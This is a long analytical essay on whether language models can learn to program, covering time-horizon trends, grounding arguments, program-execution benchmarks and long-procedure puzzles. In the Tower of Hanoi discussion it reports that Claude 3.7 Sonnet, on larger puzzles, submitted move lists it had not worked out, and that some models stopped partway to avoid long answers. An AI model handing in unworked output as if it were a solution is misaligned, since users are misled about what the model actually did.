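People who relied on the longer trend have recently guessed too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026, with 40 hours at the 80th percentile. The long-run trend alone would have given somewhat less than 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was halfway to the forecast by February, and by November the best models were at about 40 hours. The forecaster notes that the human times for the longest tasks are often guesses, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but it is clear enough that the predictions were too low.

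### Differences between domains, and messy tasks

METR's main trend covers software and closely related work. When METR compared domains in July 2025, it found horizons of similar length for programming contests, mathematics and science questions. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. But they were growing at about the same rate, which suggests that models were years behind on these tasks but still improving.

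The November 2026 update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers graded them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can't easily train a model to choose a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. That is a reasonable explanation of the gap, but it doesn't settle whether models' judgment will improve along the same curve a few years later or along a slower one.

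In its original March 2025 paper, METR rated its longer software tasks on 16 features that make work "messy", such as mistakes that can't be undone, surroundings that change mid-task, and information that the worker has to find. Models did worse on the messier tasks than task length alone would predict. But success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves, with no sign of levelling off on the messier half.

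This gives the optimist some support, but none of METR's tasks scored above 8 out of 16, and a lot of ordinary work would score higher. Naam argues that the gap between the chart and real work is widening, because the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Four months at one company is a short record, but it is still a reason to doubt that the equal pace METR found among fairly tidy tasks extends to untidy ones.

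### Why a trend in an average does not date one task

Suppose a team wants to know when models can do a particular job that takes a skilled programmer 80 hours. The best models have a time horizon of about 40 hours, and it doubles every 3.6 months, so a simple extrapolation gives next spring.

That would be right for a typical 80-hour task in METR's suite, in the sense that models would complete half of their attempts at such tasks. But a model could reach a 50% success rate either by having an even chance on every task or by always succeeding on half of the tasks and always failing on the others. The logistic curve looks the same in both cases. In the second case, models might have been able to do the team's job last year, or they might still be unable to do it at all, and we can't tell which from the horizon.

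If a job is as hard for models as a typical task eight times longer, they will be able to do it three doublings later than the trend predicts, or about 11 months. If it is as hard as a typical task 40 to 100 times longer, as operating a computer by sight was, the delay is 19 to 24 months. These figures assume that the job's difficulty for models falls at the same rate as that of other tasks. If it falls half as fast, the job gets further behind every month, and the average across tasks won't show the growing delay.

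The average could also hide a permanent barrier. If one task in 200 were impossible for language models, the best possible success rate would be 99.5%, and the fitted horizon would keep doubling almost exactly as before. A steadily rising trend therefore can't show whether such a barrier exists. It supports the expectation that models will do most tasks of a given length by a certain time, but it doesn't identify the exceptions.

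To predict when models will be able to do a particular task, a forecaster needs evidence of progress on that task or very similar ones. While the success rate is still zero, that evidence has to come from some form of partial credit. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) developed a promising measure of this kind in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They show a model a complete expert solution and measure how well it predicts each next token, giving more weight to the tokens that seem to matter. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps when it is shown the steps before them.

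This method predicted how 18 models would rank on six difficult benchmarks, including one of problems from a programming olympiad. On the olympiad problems, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text gave a correlation of 0.25. In a separate test, the method forecast scores from later in training, across an 18-fold increase in computing power, with about half the error of the alternatives.

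An 18-fold increase is much smaller than the thousandfold range of OpenAI's forecast. The method also requires a written solution. Olympiad problems have these, and experts' good solutions to the same problem look much alike. But a large program can be written in thousands of acceptable ways, so a model may assign a low probability to one expert's version simply because it would write a different one.

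## Knowing what a program does

A programmer who reads a short piece of code can usually work out what it will do when it runs. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a language model trained only on text cannot learn to do this, however much text it gets. If they were right, the general trend would not help, because loss could keep falling without the model getting any closer to this ability. Their argument deserves a careful test because they gave both a cause for the failure and a task on which it should appear.

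### The Java thought experiment

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language. For English, that something is a communicative intent, which is whatever the speaker is trying to get across. Meaning is then a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use it to evoke. For Java, e is a program and i is something more definite, the function from inputs to outputs that the program computes when it runs.

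They then imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The model can be of any kind and can train for as long as anyone likes. It gets the code and nothing else: no compiler to turn the code into something a machine can run, and no sample inputs or outputs. Afterwards somebody gives it a program and asks for the output. The argument that it must fail goes roughly like this:

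1. Anyone who has learned what Java programs mean can execute one.
2. What a program outputs is something outside its text.
3. The training data contain the texts of programs and never pair them with outputs.
4. So the data give the model nothing from which to learn the relation between the two, and more data of the same kind would not help.
5. The model therefore has not learned what the programs mean, and cannot execute them.

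Bender and Koller call the test ridiculous and patently unfair. They use it because the unfairness shows what is missing from the data.

The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because programmers write code to get something done, so what an operator does affects where they use it. If Java's designers had made `+` subtract and `-` add, loops that count upwards would contain `i = i - 1`. The code on GitHub therefore carries some evidence about what `+` does, though it may be far too little.

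Bender and Koller discuss a stronger kind of evidence, the unit tests in Java code on GitHub. A unit test is a short piece of code that checks whether a function returns the expected result. Bender and Koller agree that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them.

### What assertions can reveal

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much such tests could teach. Their analysis concerns assertions, statements that two expressions have the same value. In Python, an assertion that turns out to be false stops the program:

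```python
x = 3
assert x == 3

x = x + 2
assert x == 5

def double(n):
    return n * 2

assert double(4) == 8
```

Someone who knew no Python, but assumed that programmers write assertions they expect to hold, could learn a lot from this code. After `x = 3`, the name `x` can stand in for 3. The line `x = x + 2` can't be an equation, since no number is two more than itself, so `=` must change what `x` stands for. The last assertion fits `*` meaning multiplication, but it also fits `n * 2` meaning n plus 4. An assertion that `double(5)` is 10 would rule out the second meaning.

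Merrill and colleagues give the learner far more help than any real collection of code would. The learner may ask whether any two expressions are equal in any context, and it always gets a truthful answer. After a finite number of questions about an expression, it must produce a representation of that expression. A second procedure, which can ask no questions, must then use two representations to decide whether their expressions are equal in a given context. If its decisions are always correct, the learner can emulate the language.

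It always works if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. Plain arithmetic is an example. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries whether each one equals the expression, and stops at the first string for which the answer is yes. That string is `4` for both `2+2` and `1+3`, so they get the same representation.

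Variables break strong transparency, because `x` can be 3 on one line and 5 on the next. Merrill and colleagues prove that emulation can then be impossible, using a family of languages whose programs look like this:

```python
def leq():
    return n < M

print(leq())
```

Here `n` stands for an ordinary number written into the program, and `M` is a secret number, possibly infinite, that is fixed for the whole language. The learner needs to find out when `leq()` has the same value as `True`. Suppose `M` is infinite, so every answer is yes, and the learner stops after trying values of `n` up to 1,000. It would have had the same answers if `M` were 1,001, in which case `leq()` is false when `n` is 1,001 or more. So the learner writes down the same representation in both cases, and it must be wrong in one of them.

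The proof is correct, but a person who had only the assertions would fail in the same way. Anyone who knows `M` can run the programs easily. The proof also requires perfect accuracy and sets no limit on `n`. With a limit of a million, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough to find `M`, because each one can halve the remaining range. The proof therefore shows that assertions don't always determine what a language means, for people or for models.

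Transparency does seem to affect what real models learn. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) describes language models trained only on expressions in a strongly transparent language of propositional logic. The models could consistently evaluate and compare the expressions. This ability dropped substantially when the experimenters removed the transparency and kept everything else the same.

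### Looking for a program's states inside a model

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) investigated what a model learns from programs that do come with inputs and outputs. They used Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid, and set the grid size to 8 by 8. Its commands make the robot move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands and ran each one from five random starting grids. Each training text gave the five starting grids with the five final grids, followed by the program. The texts did not include the intermediate grids produced as the program ran.

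Jin and Rinard trained a model with 350 million parameters to predict these texts token by token. About a fifth of the way through training, the model wrote the same program of nine commands to pick up a marker, whatever the grids were. By the end, when they gave it five new pairs of grids, it wrote a program that worked for all five pairs 92.4% of the time.

To find out whether the model kept track of the robot while writing, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal numbers. The probes predicted the robot's direction, its position relative to where it started, and whether it faced an obstacle. Averaged over the three facts, the simplest probe was 63% accurate and the most powerful 82%. In the second half of training, this accuracy rose closely in step with the share of programs that worked.

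But the probe could be highly accurate even if the model's internal numbers contain little more than the starting grid and the commands written so far. A powerful enough probe could learn to follow the commands itself and work out where the robot is. In that case the probe, not the model, would have learned what the commands mean.

As a control, Jin and Rinard kept the same programs and the model's same internal numbers, but recalculated the robot's path as if "turn left" meant turn right and vice versa. Then they trained a new probe to predict the new path. If the model stores only a list of commands, the new path should be as easy to predict as the old one, because the list is equally useful for both. If the model stores the robot's real position and direction, the new probe has to convert these to fit the new meanings and should do worse. They also ran a harsher version that reassigned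 the meanings of all five commands.

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The new probes did worse in every case. Swapping left and right lowered accuracy only slightly, partly because the new path is roughly a mirror image of the old one and so is easy to calculate from it. The harsher version lowered accuracy more, but it also makes four of the five commands turn the robot, instead of two, and this alone may make the direction harder to follow. These results are decent evidence that the model represented where the robot was. But the strongest probe lost the least accuracy under both sets of changed meanings, so it was probably calculating a fair amount of the answer itself.

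Jin and Rinard also found only weak evidence that the model represented states it had not yet reached. For the state two commands ahead, the best probe reached 77.3% accuracy, against 75.6% for assuming that nothing would change. For one command ahead, it did worse than that assumption.

The experiment doesn't test the Java case, because every training text contained inputs and outputs. But it is relevant to Bender and Koller's condition about unit tests, because nobody had equipped this model to recognise the grids as inputs and outputs, and it still learned to use them through ordinary training to predict the next token. However, the programs were very simple, with no loops or conditionals.

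### Asking models for a program's output

A more direct test is to give a model a program and ask what the program will output. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) describes an early test of this kind and presents it as a way to examine Bender and Koller's criticism. The best-known version is *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), which has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. In half of the test, the model is given a function and an input and has to predict the output, and in the other half it is given the function and an output and has to find an input that produces it.

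On CRUXEval, GPT-4 predicted 81% of the functions' outputs when it reasoned in writing before answering. Code Llama 34B, an open model from Meta, predicted 46%. Gu and colleagues found that many recent models with high scores on HumanEval, which tests writing short functions, had not improved as much on CRUXEval. Writing correct code and working out what code does are therefore partly separate abilities. The CRUXEval functions were easy to follow. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), Code Llama wrote them and a filter removed any that needed complex arithmetic or many steps.

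By 2025, a much smaller model than today's best had passed 94% on the output half. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) therefore built a harder test from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to difficult programming-contest problems. In each of 400 cases, models had to predict a program's final output on two inputs, one that gives a short run and one that gives a longer run. For the longer run, they also had to predict the values of several variables at two points, partway through a loop and just after it. The models had no tools and could not run code.

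| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

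A score of 93% on real contest programs is strong evidence that language models can learn what programs do. Most of that score depends on written reasoning, which lets a model record intermediate values as a person would on paper.

The lower scores in the other columns need more careful interpretation. In one of the programs, a loop goes through a string of zeros and ones and updates a running total. For a string of 1,002 characters, the correct total is 251,502. A model could get this by following every step, recognising the algorithm or finding a formula for the total. Chen and colleagues point out that you can't tell from accuracy which of these a model did. The questions about variables also ask for the loop's working values, and a shortcut to the total may not help with those. That might explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on these questions than on the final output of the same run, but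 this is a guess, because the questions also differ in format.

The lowest scores were on 30 inputs to a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of the 120 questions correctly, and the other models answered none correctly. Few programmers would do such a long calculation by hand without a mistake, and with a computer they would simply run the routine, as an agent would. Unless somebody measures people under the same conditions, these failures are no evidence that people can do a task that models can't. They may reflect the difficulty of keeping a long calculation free of errors more than a failure to understand what each line does.

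Models that do well on familiar programs may also have learned how code usually behaves without learning to follow a language's rules. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, using a small language resembling C. They gave eleven leading models the language's formal rules along with each program. One version of the rules swapped familiar meanings, so that `+` subtracted and `-` added. Another replaced the usual operators with symbols from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script. Under the normal rules, the best accuracy at predicting the final values of variables was about 90%. Changed meanings and more complex programs reduced accuracy by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points.

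In a follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave models a much shorter task. A model only had to decide whether a program would run or break a rule, for example by dividing by zero, and name any rule it broke. The open models they tested still did especially badly when the symbols had new meanings, and their accuracy fell as programs became more complex.

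These failures are real, but they are weak evidence for the grounding objection. A model that keeps adding when the rules define `+` as subtraction has evidently learned what `+` normally does. It has trouble setting that knowledge aside, which matters much less in ordinary Java than in unfamiliar languages.

### Training on records of execution

If models lack grounding, then data about what happens when code runs should help them in a way that more code does not. In *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?*, Roychoudhury and Zeller (2025) argued that a model can't learn how a program behaves from its text alone, and suggested training on records of executions, such as which branches a program took and what values its variables had.

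*CWM* (FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes a similar attempt by Meta, the Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters. Its training data included traces of more than 120 million Python functions. A trace lists each line as the computer executes it, with the values of the local variables at that point. The data also included 3 million records of agents working on software, with the commands they gave and the responses they got. The finished model scored 94.3% on CRUXEval's output questions when it reasoned in ordinary language, and 87.7% when it wrote out a full trace.

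To see which data mattered, the team trained several 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. They also tested these models on SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real problems from open-source projects.

| Training data added | CRUXEval output | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Records of code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| The same, plus execution traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
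| The same, plus agents' work | 74.5% | 22.1% |

The first column supports a moderate version of the grounding objection. The models learned a great deal about what code does from execution records, even though they had already been trained on a very large amount of code. The second column is evidence against the stronger claim that this gap in knowledge keeps models from programming well. Closing much of the gap had no measurable effect on how well the models fixed real problems, while records of agents at work helped somewhat. The models were small and solved few of the problems, so execution records might make more difference for more capable models.

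The team also tested whether models could tell if a program would ever stop, which no single run can establish for all inputs. They used 230 small programs, half of which always stop. With reasoning, the Code World Model and Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of the same size, each got about 94% right, which suggests that a model doesn't need Meta's training for this. The team had expected the test to be hard and warns that real software is much larger.

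Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, found that text strings accounted for 73% of the Code World Model's wrong predictions on CRUXEval but only 46% of the outputs. When Rahmani nested five simple functions on other kinds of data, such as lists and numbers, the model got every example right, but with five nested string functions it got 25% right. It was about 95% accurate on these string functions one at a time, so if its errors were independent, it would have got about 79% of the nested examples right.

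Rahmani attributes the errors to the model reading tokens instead of characters. The separator `-.` is a single token by itself, but that token does not appear in the tokens for `a-.-.b`, so the model has trouble finding the places to split. This is a fault in how the model receives text, and a different division into tokens might fix it. Someone who saw only the wrong answers could easily mistake them for a failure to understand what the functions mean.

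### Whether the premise describes real models

The main reply to Bender and Koller is that nobody trains models the way the thought experiment requires. Code on the internet comes with tests, tutorials that show what an example prints, and questions that include error messages. Developers deliberately add more of this material, as Meta did. An agent can also run its code and read the result. For example, it can check how Python splits `a-.-.b` by running one line.

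Bender and Koller largely accept this reply. They write that if grounding data accompany the form, a model can conceivably learn meaning to the extent that the data represent it. This concession undermines most of the argument about programs, because a program's printed output is itself text, and so is a trace. The thought experiment therefore shows at most that a model can't learn what programs do from text with all the outputs removed, not that it can't learn this from text at all. No developer has a reason to remove the outputs.

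Access to a computer also has limits. A run shows what a program does with one input, but a programmer often needs to know what it could do with any input. Roychoudhury and Zeller stress that the possible executions multiply with each new line, and that the causes of a fault may be spread over millions of lines. They doubt that models can reason about all this without help, and expect them to need analysis tools and findings from real executions. People need the same help, and an agent can use it too. Their objection is reasonable for a language model working by itself, but it doesn't identify a task that would stay out of an agent's reach.

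### Meaning as purpose

Another answer is that running a program never supplies the kind of meaning that matters. Natalie, in *So-Called "AI" Cannot Program*, defines semantics as the interpretation that people give a structure from outside. On this view, a computer turns some ones and zeros into others, and only a person can see the result as a map to the nearest ramen restaurant. Programming is "the iterative refinement of a semantic task" until a machine can carry it out. Programmers start with a loose idea, run into a case they hadn't considered, and have to decide what they want. Natalie holds that language models can't make such choices, but concedes that they can be useful for routine chores such as writing boilerplate.

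This returns to Bender and Koller's definition for English, in which meaning involves what somebody intends. Their Java case was testable because it used outputs instead of intentions. If by definition only people contribute meaning, then no program a model writes could be evidence against the claim, however well it worked. Natalie recognizes this and does not base the argument on that definition, since a person who asks a model for a program still supplies the meaning.

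The essay also includes a practical prediction. Natalie argues that a model always produces the most likely structure given its inputs, so at best its program will behave like the average of similar programs it has seen. More often, the design will look right but be subtly wrong for the task. Natalie expects this to hold even if models become able to write large programs that run.

Taken literally, the claim is wrong about Jin and Rinard's model. Early in training it did write one program for every request, but later it wrote programs that fitted grids it had never seen, which no average program could do. The most likely program given an unusual request can itself be unusual. Developers also now reward models for code that passes tests, so "most likely" no longer describes well what training selects for. However, models had trouble with a `+` that subtracts, even though the rules stated that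 meaning outright. This is the kind of pull towards the usual that Natalie describes, and it could well be stronger when a request is incomplete.

Someone could test this fairly cheaply. Suppose a small library asks for a program to calculate late fees. Most such programs charge by the day, but this library waives the fee when a child returns the book in person, and nobody thought to mention it. The experimenters would give the same request to skilled programmers and to agents, let both ask the librarian questions, and grade the results with tests the librarian wrote beforehand. If Natalie's account is right, the agents will build the usual version more often than the programmers do, and better models will not close the gap. To support the account, the gap would have to be in noticing what is undecided, and not just in knowing how a particular organisation works, since a newly hired programmer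 wouldn't know that either.

If agents asked about exceptions as often as programmers did and built what the librarian wanted, the practical claim would be false. A defender could still say that the librarian supplied all the meaning by answering the questions, but the librarian does the same for a human programmer, and the claim would then predict no difference between the software that agents and programmers write.

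## Carrying out a long procedure without error

A model can correctly work out what each line of a program does and still make a mistake when tracing a thousand lines. Some critics think such mistakes show that a model matches a problem to patterns from its training instead of reasoning through it, so it does well on short, familiar procedures and fails as they get longer. If they are right, general progress would add more patterns but never produce the ability to follow a rule to the end.

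### Long multiplication

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on multiplication. Long multiplication is a good test because the method stays the same while the work grows with the number of digits. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes 9 single-digit products, plus carrying and adding, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25. ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit pairs right and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy was near perfect on the smallest problems and fell almost to zero on the largest. It fell in the same way on logic puzzles and on a task that involved choosing numbers from a list.

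The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, up to sizes such as three digits by three. This is close to the test nost had asked for. GPT-3 became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but it failed on larger ones. Training on fully written-out working did not help with the larger sizes. The team kept training for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, in case the general method would appear late, but saw no improvement.

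Dziri and colleagues proposed that the model was combining pieces of calculations it had already seen. They drew each calculation as a graph, linking every intermediate result to the numbers it came from, and looked for the same pieces in the training data. The pieces needed for problems the model got right appeared there much more often than those needed for problems it got wrong. Models also tended to get the easy digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong. For example, 347 × 286 must end in 2 because 7 × 6 is 42, whatever the other digits are. On one size of problem absent from the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the written working, so the model probably hadn't got those answers from the working.

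This is good evidence that GPT-3 had not learned a general method for long multiplication. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the link with the training data is a correlation, and the parts of the calculation that appear most often in the data may also be the simplest. The evidence also comes from models released in 2023 or earlier, and the failure would have to persist through several generations of better models to count as a barrier.

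### How errors compound

Dziri and colleagues also gave an explanation that doesn't depend on how the model works. Small errors compound over the steps of a procedure, as they do over the tokens of a long answer. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a procedure of 1,000 steps has about a 37% chance of success (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and one of 10,000 steps has a 0.005% chance. They proved more general versions of this and concluded that transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, will fail rapidly as problems grow.

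The same formula also gives the length of procedure that a model can finish half the time:

| Errors per step | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 693,147 |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can carry out a procedure ten times as long with the same chance of success. Compounding therefore predicts that any given model will probably fail beyond some length, something like METR's time horizon, but the formula sets no fixed limit for later models.

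The proofs also cover people. Dziri and colleagues note that they apply to any accurate way of estimating the steps, which includes a clerk with a pencil. Clerks get through long calculations by checking their work, and this is where the assumptions matter. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong and c the chance that a calculation which has already gone wrong gets back on track at the next step. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then

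sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c)·sₙ₋₁ + c

and over a long procedure the right-hand side settles at c/(c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assume that recovery happens only by luck, which makes c tiny. With ε at 0.001 and c at 0.00001, the limit is about 1%. But suppose that somebody checks after each step and repairs half of the outstanding mistakes. Then c is 0.5, the limit is 99.8%, and the proof no longer predicts failure. An agent that runs tests as it works is in this position, at least for the mistakes that its tests catch.

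### What a transformer can compute

A transformer can also work out only a limited amount before it writes anything. To produce each token, it passes the text once through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that depends on another's result has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass, and this limit stays the same however long the problem is.

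Theorists describe this limit with TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers inside TC⁰ when they answer without writing out intermediate steps.

Writing steps down changes this, because each token the model writes becomes part of the text for the next pass. A model that writes a thousand tokens of working gets a thousand passes, each of which can use the earlier results. According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a transformer's power increases with the number of steps it writes. If that number can grow as a polynomial of the problem's length, transformers can solve exactly the class P, the problems that an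 ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of steps, they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In the usual proof, the model writes down what the machine does at each step and works out the contents of the machine's memory from that record.

So this theory gives no reason why a transformer couldn't multiply long numbers. The theorems show that some setting of the network's parameters would multiply them correctly, but not that training will find that setting. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that transformers can in principle express all the tasks they studied, so GPT-3's failure is evidence about training. It belongs with the arguments about learnability that Guerzhoy identified, and a result from one model trained in one way can't settle those.

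In *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy*, a blog post for Communications of the ACM, Walid Saba draws a much stronger conclusion from the theory of computation, that nobody can ever automate programming. He argues that an AI has to run a program to make sure it solves a problem, and if the program keeps running, the AI can't know whether it will ever stop. Checking the test with another program only raises the same problem again. Like Hüttel's proof, this argument applies equally to programmers, who set a time limit on the test and carry on, and an agent can do the same.

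### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known evidence on long procedures comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple. It used four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of N discs to another peg, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ᴺ − 1 |
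| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for N = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange N stacked blocks into a given order | roughly proportional to N |

A model had to write out the complete list of moves within 64,000 tokens and without tools. It got 25 attempts at each size. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move failed the whole attempt. The solution didn't have to be the shortest possible.

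Shojaee and colleagues tested five reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. On every puzzle, each model's accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves, and the models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight. Versions of Claude and DeepSeek without the long reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles and worse on medium ones, and their accuracy also fell to about zero on the largest.

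The researchers also gave the models the standard recursive algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi. To move N discs, it moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, then moves the N − 1 back on top of it. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of discs. An algorithm for Checker Jumping didn't help either, but that is weaker evidence because the algorithm tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to do a long search.

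Other details suggested that length was not the whole problem. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, the model began to write less reasoning, even though it had plenty of its budget left. With ten discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake, but with twelve it went wrong before move 50. In River Crossing with three pairs, it failed at about the fourth of eleven moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models may have seen few of them in training.

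Claude's collapse is too steep to be explained by errors compounding at a constant rate over more moves. According to Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Apple's chart shows that Claude solved fewer than 80% of the seven-disc puzzles and almost none with eight discs. Seven discs take 127 moves and eight take 255, so a model that solves 80% of the seven-disc puzzles should solve about 64% of those with eight if its error rate per move stays the same. Even if Claude solved only half of the seven-disc puzzles, it should have solved about a quarter of those with eight. Its error rate per move must therefore have risen sharply. Compounding alone could explain DeepSeek-R1's collapse at nine discs, because it solved only 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles, and a constant error rate would reduce that to about 3% with nine.

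### Marcus's reading and the replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, took the results as support for what he has argued since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training examples but tend to fail outside it. Failure on the Tower of Hanoi seemed especially embarrassing, because Herbert Simon had solved it with an AI program in 1957 and solutions are easy to find online. Marcus also quotes Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, who stressed that models did no better when they only had to follow the supplied steps.

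Marcus concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight discs, which weakens the argument. He answers that people invented computers to do such work reliably, and that a general AI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. That is a reasonable thing to want from a product, but it doesn't help to show that people can do something models can't. Apple's experiment also had no human comparison. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan says in a reply, *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, that he almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 moves without an error and would write a script instead.

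The most popular objection was that the answers were too long for the models to write. It circulated widely in Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus. Lawsen later called it a joke that was full of errors, as The Decoder reported, so it carries no authority of its own. But anybody can check the arithmetic, which assumes about ten tokens per move:

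| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could have written the answer for thirteen discs or more, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes from a later version of the paper. But the limit can't explain a collapse at eight discs, where the answer uses only about 4% of the available tokens, as Marcus points out in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*.

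Chan reran the Tower of Hanoi test and found a better explanation for the results at larger sizes. From nine discs upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full solution would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working it out. Another replication, which Lawsen cites, found models stopping partway to avoid a long answer. This behaviour explains the drop in written reasoning that puzzled Apple's researchers. Chan regards it as good judgment, which is fair when a model declines the task or offers a program, but less fair when it submits a list it hasn't worked out. Claude may also have stopped working out the moves at eight discs, which would explain why its error rate jumped there, but Chan reports this behaviour only from nine.

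Some of the puzzles had no solution. Nobody can complete the River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, and the simulator had marked every attempt as a failure. This was a serious flaw in the test, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases. They replied that the models had mostly collapsed by three pairs, where a solution exists and takes only 11 moves. The correction therefore leaves the main finding in place. To answer the suggestion that random choices between likely tokens had caused the errors, the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token, and it collapsed with one fewer disc.

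The most important reply for programming is that models could solve the puzzle by writing code. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a function that prints the moves for fifteen discs. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Marcus calls this a victory for combining neural networks with symbolic methods such as code. He and Apple's researchers also compare it to a student using software in an exam meant to test integration by hand. Marcus adds that a model may only be retrieving a famous program.

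He is right about retrieval. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so a model's ability to write that program is little evidence that it could write an unfamiliar one. But the exam comparison doesn't apply to whether models can program, because writing code is then the skill being tested. Apple's result concerns whether a model can carry out a procedure by writing out the steps itself, which programmers rarely have to do.

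Newer models still lose accuracy on long calculations without tools. In the test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the outputs of contest programs less accurately when the runs were longer. Those runs are often much harder than a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and the model still predicted most of the outputs, so models can probably get much further before failing than they could in 2025.

### A million moves

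In June 2025, Chan conceded that no language model could write out the 32,767 moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs. By November, a system called MAKER had solved the puzzle with twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes how it worked.
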